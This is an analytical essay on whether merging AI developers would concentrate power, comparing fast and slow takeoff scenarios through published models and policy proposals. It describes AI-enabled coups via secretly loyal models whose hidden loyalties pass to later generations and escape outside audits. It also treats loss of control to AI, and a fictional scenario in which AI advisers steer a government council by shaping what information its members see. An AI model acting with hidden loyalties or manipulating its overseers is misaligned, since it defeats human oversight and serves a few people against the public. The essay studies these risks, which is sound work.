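| Software | Research on AI software | Training a model (about 3 months) | about 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the US |
| AI-technology | Chip research as well | Refitting factories and producing new chips (many months) | about 75% | The same owners, plus chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
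| Full-stack | The physical work of making chips as well | Building new factories (years) | about 90% | All of these, plus mining, construction and energy firms in many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

The loops that take longest are also the most likely to sustain themselves. If robots can build every part of a chip factory, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots increases output further. The returns to software research are much less certain. The slower explosions could also produce larger gains. Forethought estimates that better software could multiply the effective computing power available to AI by about 10^12, compared with about 10^23 for a full-stack explosion that uses energy captured on Earth.

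A takeoff could therefore change type partway through. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software and chip design aren't enough to accelerate progress, so AI improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until automated industry takes over. Progress eventually becomes extremely fast, but only after years of construction. In another scenario, a rapid software explosion ends after making software about a thousand times more efficient, and the hardware loops start later and slowly. If the leader hasn't secured its position by then, other companies and countries get another chance to catch up.

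The software loop is the fastest because it doesn't require building anything new. For the same reason, a company that already has the chips can run it with very little help from anyone else. A company that needs a new generation of chips depends on designers, equipment makers and factories, any of which could refuse or sell to a rival. So Forethought expects that power could be very concentrated in a software explosion and would be broadly distributed in a full-stack one.

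### Concentrated and distributed takeoff

On Ngo's spectrum from concentrated to distributed takeoff, a software explosion could be at the concentrated end and a full-stack explosion near the distributed end, but neither has to be.

A fast takeoff can be distributed across several developers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which improvements shared among research groups make progress across the whole field self-amplifying, even though no group could sustain the acceleration alone. If each developer depends on the others' discoveries, none of them can run the feedback loop alone without slowing down. A slow takeoff, even one lasting twenty years, could still be concentrated in one country if its government merged the country's developers and banned frontier training elsewhere.

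The spectrum combines the number of organisations with the number of countries, and consolidation may change only one of them. If five American developers went through a software explosion together, the takeoff would be concentrated in one country but not in one company. Merging them would end the competition between them but leave the number of countries the same. In a takeoff that depends on new chips, the merged project would still have to deal with foreign suppliers, who would have some power over it but could no longer choose between several American developers.

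The consolidation argument depends on both which feedback loop drives takeoff and how long takeoff lasts. A software explosion over eighteen months could leave outsiders with less influence than a hardware-driven takeoff over ten months. A hardware-driven takeoff would probably take longer than ten months, though, so duration is still a useful guide to outsiders' influence unless governments or developers change who can take part.

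### What the evidence from 2026 adds

AI companies have published figures on how much of their research AI already does. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic also says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, compared with low single digits in January 2025. OpenAI says it uses AI assistance in practically all areas of the company. All of this is self-reported, and the companies choose what to measure and when to publish it.

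The figures also measure how much work AI does, not how much faster AI improves. If AI instantly completed 26% of the work and the rest took as long as before, a project would progress about 35% faster. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps humans with the remaining work and does things nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could be smaller if people have to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

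Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They consider three effects:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, which is close to r
- how much research effort in effect grows when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

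They express each as the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause, then multiply the three numbers. If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power.

Using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to measure capability, they roughly calculated that the loop sustains itself if each one-point gain makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents came out, the increase has been about 9% per point, so on this estimate a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun. But the estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the effect appears to be growing, so the calculation doesn't rule out an acceleration in the near future.

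Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration could be narrow. AI might get much better at improving algorithms, where it can check results quickly, while making less progress on tasks that matter to the wider economy. It might also speed up only part of AI research. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and other parts of the process then limit progress. A company with a large lead in training efficiency could still be only slightly ahead in biology or manufacturing. It might have a larger lead in hacking, which is closer to the coding tasks where AI improves fastest.

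Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet crossed the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Chan's co-authors include the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Using estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, they calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

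This depends on r staying that high and on no other bottleneck slowing progress, such as a shortage of computing power or tasks that AI can't do. Davidson and Houlden expect r to decline, which makes a sustained tenfold speedup harder to reach. The two forecasts also aren't independent, because Davidson worked on both and they apply the same kind of model to similar historical data. So their agreement that an explosion is possible is weaker evidence than it might seem.

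Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. That wouldn't settle how fast takeoff would be, because a company that automated most of its research might still spend most of its time waiting for experiments. To estimate its speed, outsiders would need to know how developers divide their spending among human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found rough public estimates for staff and experiments, but none for the computing power developers use to run AI researchers.

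## Whether a fast takeoff concentrates power even without consolidation

According to Premise 3, the leading developer in a fast takeoff gains a decisive advantage whether or not the developers have merged. In Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it.

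### How the first project could end up governing the world

The argument starts with a choice every developer must make about who writes the principles an AI follows and who decides what it does when those principles are unclear or need changing. The obvious candidate is the project's own board. If the board keeps that role and the AI obeys, the project controls its AGI and the later systems the AGI helps build.

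A large intelligence explosion would then quickly turn AGI into superintelligence. With that lead, the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It could still give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative and claim only that current evidence can't rule it out.

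They think the outcome depends on how fast AI progress is, how long the fast progress lasts and how much the project can do without outsiders. A shortfall in any one of these can cancel the advantage from the other two. Two weeks at 30 times normal speed produce only a little more than a year of normal progress. If progress stays at normal speed for ten years, a project that starts with a four-month lead still has a four-month lead at the end. A project that needs new chips from Taiwan halfway through still needs its suppliers to cooperate, however fast it is progressing.

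The note also assumes that the project can align its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that an intelligence explosion makes a loss of control more likely, and that a developer that has lost control of its AI has no decisive advantage. If the developer loses control, Premise 3 is false, because power goes to the AI. But this isn't a power-concentration argument against consolidation, since no small group of humans ends up in charge with or without a merger.

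### Rules that could hold a leader back

Davidson and Hadshar, in their Forethought note on a single Western project, suggest three ways to stop the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. The first is outside oversight of how it trains and uses its AI, which would restrict what the leader can do with its capability lead without reducing that lead. Inspectors would need tools good enough to understand the systems they inspect, and they may not have them after a fast takeoff. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, expects society to rely more and more on AI to police AI, and fears that only the leading company's AI would be good enough to police that company's systems.

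A second rule would require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Customers, competitors and public agencies would all become more capable as the leader did. Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has asked how a company could stop a model it sells from helping its competitors. One reply was that it would use its best models internally and sell weaker or narrower ones. Cotra's version of the rule would prevent this by requiring a company to offer for sale any model that it uses itself. A leader that wanted its chips for its own research could still choose to sell very little access, so the rule would have to set a minimum quantity as well as a price.

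Under the third rule, the leader would have to sell other developers the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold gain as one year of progress at the recent rate. This roughly fits an estimate used by Chan and colleagues that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every four and a half months. At that rate a tenfold gain takes about 15 months, and growth in computing power shortens that time. The rule would therefore limit the leader's advantage to about a year of progress at the recent rate.

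That holds only if the sale is immediate. If safety tests, contracts and a secure transfer take 30 days, the gap is one year plus whatever progress the leader makes in that time. The table compares this gap with the one that a four-month calendar lead would produce without any rule.

| Speed of AI progress | Time the leader needs for one normal year of progress | Gap without the rule | Gap with the rule and a 30-day delay |
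|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times normal | 4 months | 1 year | 1 year (the rule has no effect) |
| 10 times normal | 5 weeks | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 30 times normal | 12 days | 10 years | 3.5 years |
| 100 times normal | 4 days | 33 years | 9 years |

The rule would still help a lot at 30 times normal speed. At 100 times, almost all of the remaining gap comes from the delay, and a regulator that needs a month to approve a sale is far too slow. A trustee could hold copies of the leader's models in advance and release each one automatically when it falls far enough behind the leader's best model. But someone would still have to measure effective compute, which requires access to the leader's secret algorithms, and the measure misses improvements made after training.

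Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers also consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Regulators could then keep up with the sales. However, a government that can enforce such a limit can prevent the fast takeoff itself. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing every company except its favourite.

Selling weights doesn't equalise computing power either. Pilz, Heim and Brown find that as training becomes cheaper, more developers can reach a given level of performance, but those with the most computing power can also reach a higher one. A developer that buys last year's model and has a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of it as the leader can. Cotra points out that keeping several companies level also tightens the race and leaves them less time to make their AI safe.

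Davidson and Hadshar accept that the leader would still be hugely powerful even with such rules in force. They hope to prevent a decisive advantage, which seems reasonable for a takeoff at around ten times normal speed, provided the rules exist before it starts. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise treats agreements to share power as feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Governments are far from having such rules ready. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting laws either don't adequately cover the AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify what companies must report about it. A regulator might therefore be unaware of a model that it should be demanding.

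### A company still has a government above it

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is less likely to become a world government than a state project or a coalition of states. A company's own government starts with far more hard power than the company, can monitor it, and can seize it or threaten to. In the United States, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. The government might use these powers to take control of all frontier training.

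A company could try to avoid a confrontation by growing larger than everyone else. Davidson works through this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. The current stock is worth about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

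Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. At that rate, the $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided he should have based the estimate on the much better AI that would exist after a software explosion, which makes fast doubling more plausible. He still considers the outcome unlikely, partly because the government would have strong security reasons to step in while the factories were being built.

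If the government runs the merged project, it can no longer act as an outside check on the developer, because it owns the developer. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, a race to build it also threatens liberal democracy. A private merger would leave the government outside the project but would still weaken its oversight. When there are five developers, officials can buy AI from the second-best to examine what the best is doing, but after a merger they would have to trust the company they are supposed to be checking.

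The obvious reply is that the government may act too late. Cotra describes a leader whose AI the police and the armed forces have come to depend on. She also considers a leader that does not sell its best AI and uses it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. A government has to notice such a company before it can seize it, and much of the automation of AI research could happen without outsiders seeing it. This reply is strong if takeoff lasts three weeks but weaker if it lasts ten months, because a government can requisition a data centre much faster than that.

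Even a successful government intervention may concentrate power. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that if a private company is about to build AGI, its government will hurriedly take over the project. The state then gains the company's decisive advantage, so merging projects earlier under the same government would have added little to the final concentration of power. Consolidation adds much more if the government could have kept the company in check through inspections, access rules and the threat of seizure, without taking it over.

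### Pooled computing power and the rest of the world

A company that is ahead of its American competitors may not be far enough ahead of China to have a decisive advantage. Merging the American developers could change that by using all their chips for one model.

Suppose that five American developers have equal amounts of computing power and pool all of it. If ten times as much effective compute is worth a year of normal progress, five times as much is worth about eight months. Finke assumes a seven-month lead over the best Chinese models, so pooling would extend the lead to 15 months. Suppose also that each side moves at ten times normal speed once its takeoff begins, and that software has room for 11 more years of progress at normal speed, the median in Davidson and Houlden's model. The American side then reaches the ceiling in about 13 months. By that point, China has made about five years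 of takeoff progress if the American lead was seven months, but hasn't begun its takeoff if the lead was 15 months.

This example overstates the benefit of merging, because real developers are unequal and use many of their chips to serve customers. Extra computing power also speeds up research less than it helps a single training run. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, five times as many AI researchers make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. Davidson and Hadshar add that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative, and that China might centralise its own development in response. Pooling could therefore add much less than eight months, or nothing.

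A merger could also help a country gain economic dominance without a war. Davidson considers what happens if AGI makes growth accelerate as an economy gets larger, which he notes most economists don't expect. He uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's initial output, t is time and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Take two blocs that don't trade with each other and start with 60% and 40% of world output. On this formula, the larger bloc's output would become infinite at some finite date, which can't really happen, but the path towards that date is informative. After 90% of the time has passed, the larger bloc has about 86% of world output. After 99%, it has 98%.

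The US produces about a quarter of world output, and together with its allies more than half. Davidson thinks the main obstacle to a country outgrowing the rest of the world is that technology spreads. Competing American companies would sell their AI to German factory owners, for example, and much of the new industry would then be built in Germany. To stop this, a country would need tight internal coordination and a willingness to give up valuable sales. Merging its AI developers would remove much of the competition that spreads the technology. RAND, an American research institute, describes a wider disagreement between people who expect rivals to catch up eventually and people who think an early leader in AGI could lock in its position.

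Other countries might threaten war or withhold essential parts for making chips until the leader shares its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states could steal the models or sabotage the data centres. They rate current AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the most determined operations by a well-resourced state. Theft might prevent an American monopoly, but it would spread power only to the government that stole the models.

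Consolidation across borders weakens several of these checks. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that a coalition of governments would be harder to restrain than a single country, because it would have more hard power and fewer potential adversaries, and could include the entire chip supply chain. Forethought's international project would include several of the chip-making countries that could otherwise cut off a dominant American project.

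A defender of premise 3 can answer that pooling makes no difference if takeoff is fast enough, because one company would overtake every country anyway. That may be true at 100 times normal speed. At three times, the seven-month lead equals less than two years of progress at normal speed, and a merger that doubled the lead could matter a lot. The slower case has much more weight in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

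### Who wins and how many people are in control

Even if one project is bound to win, a merger may change which project that is and who runs it. MacAskill and Hadshar fear that a private company would align its AGI to its chief executive, or to a corporate structure that the chief executive could outmanoeuvre. At best, they think, power would rest with the largest shareholders. They prefer governments to companies because democracy has at least some record of controlling political power, and several governments to one because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian.

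They also count the people represented. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens is a change of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions of people to all eight billion adds only about one more. The comparison is a good argument against autocracy, but it measures representation rather than control. Under Forethought's own voting plan, governments representing hundreds of millions of people would take part, but the US administration could still run the project day to day. MacAskill's proposal for that project, also written for Forethought, lists the concentration of power as one of his main hesitations about it compared with well-regulated private development.

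*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) explains what might be wrong with any winner, however good its intentions. The title refers to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that gives its owner the power to dominate everyone else and corrupts those who try to use it. Cotton-Barratt thinks a project that gains enough power to take over the world does something illegitimate, because everyone else suddenly depends on its goodwill. He compares them to slaves, who are unfree even if their master treats them well.

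In his more practical account of corruption, people and organisations behave well partly because others reward good behaviour and punish bad. A project that nobody can punish loses that pressure. People around it may also stop passing on bad news, and those most willing to cut corners may rise to the top. Two or three strong projects could hold one another to account and would have to compete for customers, though they might also collude.

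The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt allows that a single winner may be inevitable or even the best available option. If it is inevitable, his objection to domination applies equally to a merged project and to the winner of a race, so it isn't a reason to prefer either. His view of consent may even favour an early merger. He thinks a coalition would be more legitimate if citizens had agreed to it, and that such agreement is hard to get early in a fast takeoff. A coalition formed years before the takeoff could at least ask for it, unlike a company that wins in the middle of one.

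However, settling the matter early is dangerous because an organisation that expects to become supremely powerful will attract people who want that power, and announcing a merger shows them which organisation to join. The design of the merged project therefore matters a great deal. Power could end up less concentrated than in a race if the project is a coalition whose members can block one another. A national project that answers to one president could leave power about as concentrated as a company under one chief executive would, and the president would already command an army.

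### What premise 3 needs

A fast takeoff alone is not enough for premise 3 to hold, because five conditions must be met. First, AI progress has to stay many times faster than normal for long enough, on chips the leader already has, without rivals shortening their lag behind the leader. Second, the leader has to keep control of its own AI. Third, governments must have failed to set up working rules on access and sales in advance. Fourth, the leader's own government must act too late. Fifth, other states must be unable to steal the models or stop the project by force. If each condition had an independent 70% chance, all five would hold only about 17% of the time. They aren't independent, since a faster takeoff gives every government less time to react, so the real chance could be much higher.

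The argument for consolidation also depends on whether a single winner would have as much power, held by as few people, as a merged project would. This is most plausible if the takeoff is driven by software, lasts a few weeks, and happens before anyone has prepared for it. A very small group would then probably dominate with or without a merger, unless the merger had created a coalition whose members could restrain one another. If the takeoff lasted most of a year, governments and foreign rivals would still have time to act, and a merger could remove the checks that would have stopped any single company from taking over.

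## What consolidation adds to concentration when takeoff is slow

In a slow takeoff, a developer with a four-month lead doesn't get far ahead of the others. If AI progress is twice as fast as normal, that lead equals only eight months of progress at the normal speed. Premise 4 therefore looks plausible, and according to premise 5, a merger would replace several roughly equal developers with one dominant project. How much power this would concentrate depends on how well the separate developers would have restrained one another and whether they would have stayed separate and roughly equal throughout the takeoff.

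### What rivals do for everyone else

In their Forethought note on a single Western project, Davidson and Hadshar describe several ways a merger would concentrate power. One is that it removes the people best placed to expose wrongdoing. Engineers at a competing company may be able to tell that a model favours its maker, and their employer gains if the public finds out. After a merger, they work for the project they would otherwise have exposed. The merged project also has less reason to guarantee that its AI serves its users rather than its owners, because users have no alternative to switch to.

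Rival AI companies monitor one another imperfectly. They can test the products a competitor sells, but they learn about its internal systems only through leaks and former staff, and they have little reason to complain about a practice they share. Their monitoring is more useful in a slow takeoff, when the models on sale are usually not far behind the internal ones.

A merger would also weaken the incentive to sell advanced AI widely. Competing companies try to release better products sooner, reach more people and charge less. A single project might still want revenue, but it could wait longer to release its models. If AI progresses at twice the normal speed and competition makes developers release their best models within six months, the public is at most one year of normal progress behind. If a single project instead keeps its best models to itself for three years, the public is six years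 behind. By comparison, a four-month lead in a takeoff at ten times normal speed produces a gap of 3.3 years. A monopoly that withholds its models could therefore get as far ahead of everyone else in a slow takeoff as premise 3 expects the leader to get in a fast one.

Chinese developers could limit this gap. At that speed, if their best models stayed seven months behind and anyone could use them, the American public would be only about 14 months of normal progress behind. This limit would disappear if the US government banned Chinese models or Chinese companies stopped releasing them.

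Davidson and Hadshar also expect a merger to bring AI development closer to the US government. They think any frontier developer will work closely with the government, but the president and other officials have limited attention. A single project would get more of it, along with more of the state's other resources. The project and the government would also become less independent of each other, leaving fewer separate centres of power.

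How much consolidation adds to concentration depends on what the government would have done without a merger. It could work just as closely with five companies through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. But five companies are harder to direct than one, and a company with other customers can refuse an order more easily than a merged project whose only important customer is the government.

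### Why a promise is weaker than a rival

A merged project could have rules to limit its power. Davidson and Hadshar suggest letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. The rules could also require the project to be open about what its AI can do, and forbid it from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. But Davidson and Hadshar think such checks would be less robust than competition because the checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival".

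If one of five companies stops selling its best model, customers can switch to a competitor without anyone intervening, but if a merged project does so, someone has to notice, challenge the decision and win. The government is the obvious enforcer, but it may own the project, depend on it for military AI or prefer to keep the best models from the public. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power, and they have seen no plan they consider nearly robust enough.

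Competition depends on policy too, since governments can stop enforcing antitrust law. But merging five companies takes a deliberate step, while a government can let a check on the merged project lapse by doing nothing. A slow takeoff still makes promised checks more credible, because courts, legislatures and voters have time to respond when a project breaks its promises. Regulators have supervised electricity monopolies for decades, but those companies didn't supply the army's soldiers or the regulators' advisers, and an AI monopoly might supply both.

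Some designs would keep part of the competition. In one that Davidson and Hadshar suggest, the project would do only pre-training (the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model) and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Those companies would have the money and the motive to sue if the project cut them off. But they would still depend on the project for every new model, so they would probably criticize it more cautiously than independent developers would.

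### Three routes to a coup

The greatest danger of concentrated power is that a small group makes its control permanent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI that surpasses human experts could help such a group seize a state, including an established democracy. It describes three risk factors: singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

A singularly loyal AI workforce openly obeys one person or a small group. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI could replace all of these people. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robots under pressure from a rival power and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then obey some illegal orders.

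Having several developers is a weak protection against this. A president who wants obedient robots needs only one willing supplier, and competition for the contract might make it easier to find one. But having several developers does allow a government to split the order. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from multiple providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A merger would leave the US military with one domestic supplier of frontier AI.

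Secretly loyal AI appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. A chief executive could tell a company's AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to later ones, until some of them ran military systems. As of 2025, AI systems trained to deceive used basic methods that were easy to discover. Detection will also improve, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to its models and training data.

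A merger considerably increases this risk. If one project is far more capable than everyone else, no outsider has the expertise to audit its systems. Its customers also share a single point of failure. Suppose four developers each supply a quarter of an army's robots. Conspirators who compromise one developer control a quarter of the robots, but if the four had merged, they would control all of them. A quarter could still be enough for a coup, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by keeping other forces from intervening, but the remaining robots could at least resist.

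Exclusive access means only a few people can use the AI best suited to seizing power, such as systems for designing weapons, hacking or planning strategy. Some of this concentration happens inside each developer and doesn't require a merger. Executives could demand unrestricted access for themselves while limiting everyone else's, and once AI does the research, they may no longer need human researchers who would know what the models can do. Five separate developers could become five small groups of executives, each with a large AI workforce. These groups might keep one another in check, but ordinary citizens would have little part in it.

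A merger removes rivals with comparable AI, along with the commercial pressure they create to sell the best systems. Davidson and colleagues think a coup is a serious risk even with several similarly capable companies, but significantly more likely with one. They advise governments to avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

### A fictional merger

*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario in which a government takes charge of AI development. In 2029, an American company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, including some in China, reach the same point within months. The US government responds with Project Fortress, which puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's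 security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and another company, Paradox, control of 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to economic collapse and let China overtake the US, and the proposal fails. By 2035, the executives of the two companies could seize control of the council but have no need to, because their AI drafts most proposals, evaluates the options and determines what information the other members see.

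The scenario begins with an intelligence explosion, so it isn't a pure case of slow takeoff. Because it's fiction, it can't show how likely these events are, but it does show how control could become more concentrated over six years without a coup. The biased AI leaves technical traces, but outsiders only have access to less advanced models, which can't detect them. A president with access to an independent developer's best AI could have used it to check the forecasts. Consolidation isn't the only cause of the outcome, since Apex already had an early lead and fear of China made people accept both the project and its advice.

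### Whether high costs would leave only one developer

So far we have compared one project with several developers. Consolidation would add much less concentration if the number of developers were going to fall to one anyway.

Frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model is very expensive, but serving each additional customer costs little. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate that frontier development costs were rising 2.5-fold a year, and they expected the number of frontier projects to shrink partly for this reason. A leader could also use its profits to buy more chips or lobby for restrictions on its competitors.

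Davidson and Hadshar reply in the Forethought note that high costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can take half the revenue and still cover its costs. By the same reasoning, a market with revenue six times the cost of training has room for six developers. If revenue then doubles every year while training costs grow 2.5-fold, there is room for only two after four years, though there is still room for six if revenue keeps pace with costs. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly, and competition may produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending.

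Frontier AI development did not move steadily towards monopoly in the years up to 2025. Davidson and colleagues point out that, in a dataset of the models with the highest training costs, four groups developed the models from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty developed those since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has also fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about two years. It would be too far behind to compete at the frontier, but it could still serve many customers. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless think the forces reducing the number of frontier developers are stronger overall.

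If costs reduce five developers to two, power becomes more concentrated without a merger. But the public still has a second source of AI and someone with the skill to examine what the leader sells. The public would lose both if the last two developers merged, so consolidation could add a lot to concentration even if the number of developers was already falling.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

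Another possibility is that developers stay in business but one pulls far ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models when a temporary lead in AGI fades and when it keeps growing. The model has a leader and a follower, each of which can be an economic bloc or a single country. It tracks the leader's advantage in AI quality, in how widely it uses its AI and in the hardware available to run it. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, after which the gaps can close or widen.

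When hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, the core of the model is

dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx − cz

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, for instance by producing data to learn from, and ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use. The leader's advantage in use fades at rate c. If a is positive, the leader's advantage in quality grows by itself because better AI helps build still better AI, so the gaps always widen.

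They can also widen when a is negative. If the advantage in quality fades at rate d, so that a = −d, the leader still pulls away when

βρ > cd.

In one of Sytsma's examples, both advantages fade at a rate of 0.2 and both feedbacks have a strength of 0.9. The feedbacks multiply to 0.81, far above the 0.04 needed to overcome the fading. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more from that use and earn still more.

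Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. After 20 years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in about half of the runs. To reach that gap from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. In about 28% of the runs, the gap was on course to keep widening, but the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. In the remaining fifth or so, the gap was closing. Longer head starts mostly made the divergence more extreme without making it much more common.

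These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive value of *a*. But the model drew *a* uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 62% of all runs would have had a positive value by assumption. Nearly 80% of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The ranges for β and ρ run from 0 to 1 because, as Sytsma acknowledges, there is no empirical precedent for either.

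The 80% result isn't limited to fast takeoff, because an advantage can reinforce itself slowly. If *a* is 0.1, a gap in quality takes about seven years to double without help from the other loops. In a shorter version of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median run took about ten years to reach the hundredfold gap when *a* was positive and about 14.5 years when it wasn't. Slow takeoff alone therefore doesn't guarantee premise 4.

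The better reply is that the self-reinforcing advantage arises when one developer automates AI research and the others don't. Sytsma calculated the upper limit for *a* by assuming that only the leader does so, and that a quarter of the resulting speedup remains as a lasting advantage after the technology spreads. If several developers automate their research at about the same time, as premise 4 implies, each has its own feedback loop and none has much of an advantage over the others.

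The model is about blocs, so it can't directly show whether one American company would outgrow another. Companies have similar feedback loops, since customers provide data and revenue pays for chips. But American developers hire one another's staff and compete for the same customers, so their leads probably fade faster than a country's would. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and stays under its operators' control. The model leaves out alliances and third countries, and it measures income rather than political or military power.

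A dominant bloc can also contain many centres of power. If the US became a hundred times richer than its rivals, five competing developers would still divide control of its AI. A merged project would control the AI of a country that no other country could restrain. Sytsma's result is therefore a poor argument that a merger would add little to concentration, and if the result holds, a merger may even be more dangerous.

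Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower tries to hold the leader back once the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest package of restrictions on the leader's hardware and AI progress prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where a was not positive, but in only about 12% of cases where it was. With a medium-strength package, the figures were 68% and 6%. Earlier action generally worked better. A government would have more power over a company than one bloc has over another, so it could probably stop a company that was slowly outgrowing its competitors if it acted before becoming dependent on that company.

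### How fast technology spreads

Davidson's analysis of whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world treats the spread of technology as the main obstacle. Kokotajlo disputes this because he expects copying, like leaks and spying, to stay at human speed. If the leader progresses at 100 times normal speed and a foreign company takes six months to copy one of its products, the leader will have made another 50 years of normal progress by the time the copy is ready. Spies will also be unable to recruit the leader's researchers once AI has replaced them.

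Davidson answers that AI should speed up copying as well as invention. They disagree partly because Davidson imagines that companies in other countries can buy or build AI close to the frontier, while Kokotajlo imagines that they have only their human engineers, or AI six months behind in an extremely fast intelligence explosion. Davidson accepts that copying could be too slow in Kokotajlo's scenario, but thinks the followers would get roughly equal AI once software progress levelled off. If building robots and factories took many more years, the followers could still catch up. Kokotajlo expects industry to grow so quickly that the leader would have most of the world's useful capacity by then.

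His argument is much weaker for a slow takeoff. If progress runs at twice the normal speed, a company that takes six months to copy a product ends up only a year of normal progress behind, which hurts it commercially, but it could still catch up.

However, a merger could create the unequal access that Kokotajlo's argument requires, because it would remove the competition that spreads American AI abroad. Davidson adds that if a single project developed a technology itself, it would have a strong reason to stop foreign companies from using its AI to copy that technology. Such a project could leave followers without frontier AI for years, even in a slow takeoff.

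### How much of the concentration a merger would cause

How much consolidation adds to concentration depends on how likely one company is to end up alone anyway, and on how well the merged project is governed. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a small group gains unchecked control 10% of the time if several developers survive, and 50% of the time if one company becomes a monopoly without a merger. Suppose also that a merged project leads to the same outcome 50% of the time if its checks fail, and 25% of the time if most of them hold.

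| Chance of a monopoly without a merger | Risk without a merger | Added by a merger with failed checks | Added by a merger with working checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 40 points | 15 points |
| 20% | 18% | 32 points | 7 points |
| 50% | 30% | 20 points | −5 points |

A merger adds a lot of concentration in every row if its checks fail. If they work, it adds much less, and it reduces the risk where an ungoverned monopoly was otherwise as likely as not. This fits Davidson and Hadshar's view that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. But they expect good versions of both to depend on a competent government. A government that can keep a merged project in check could probably regulate several companies well too, which would lower the risk without a merger.

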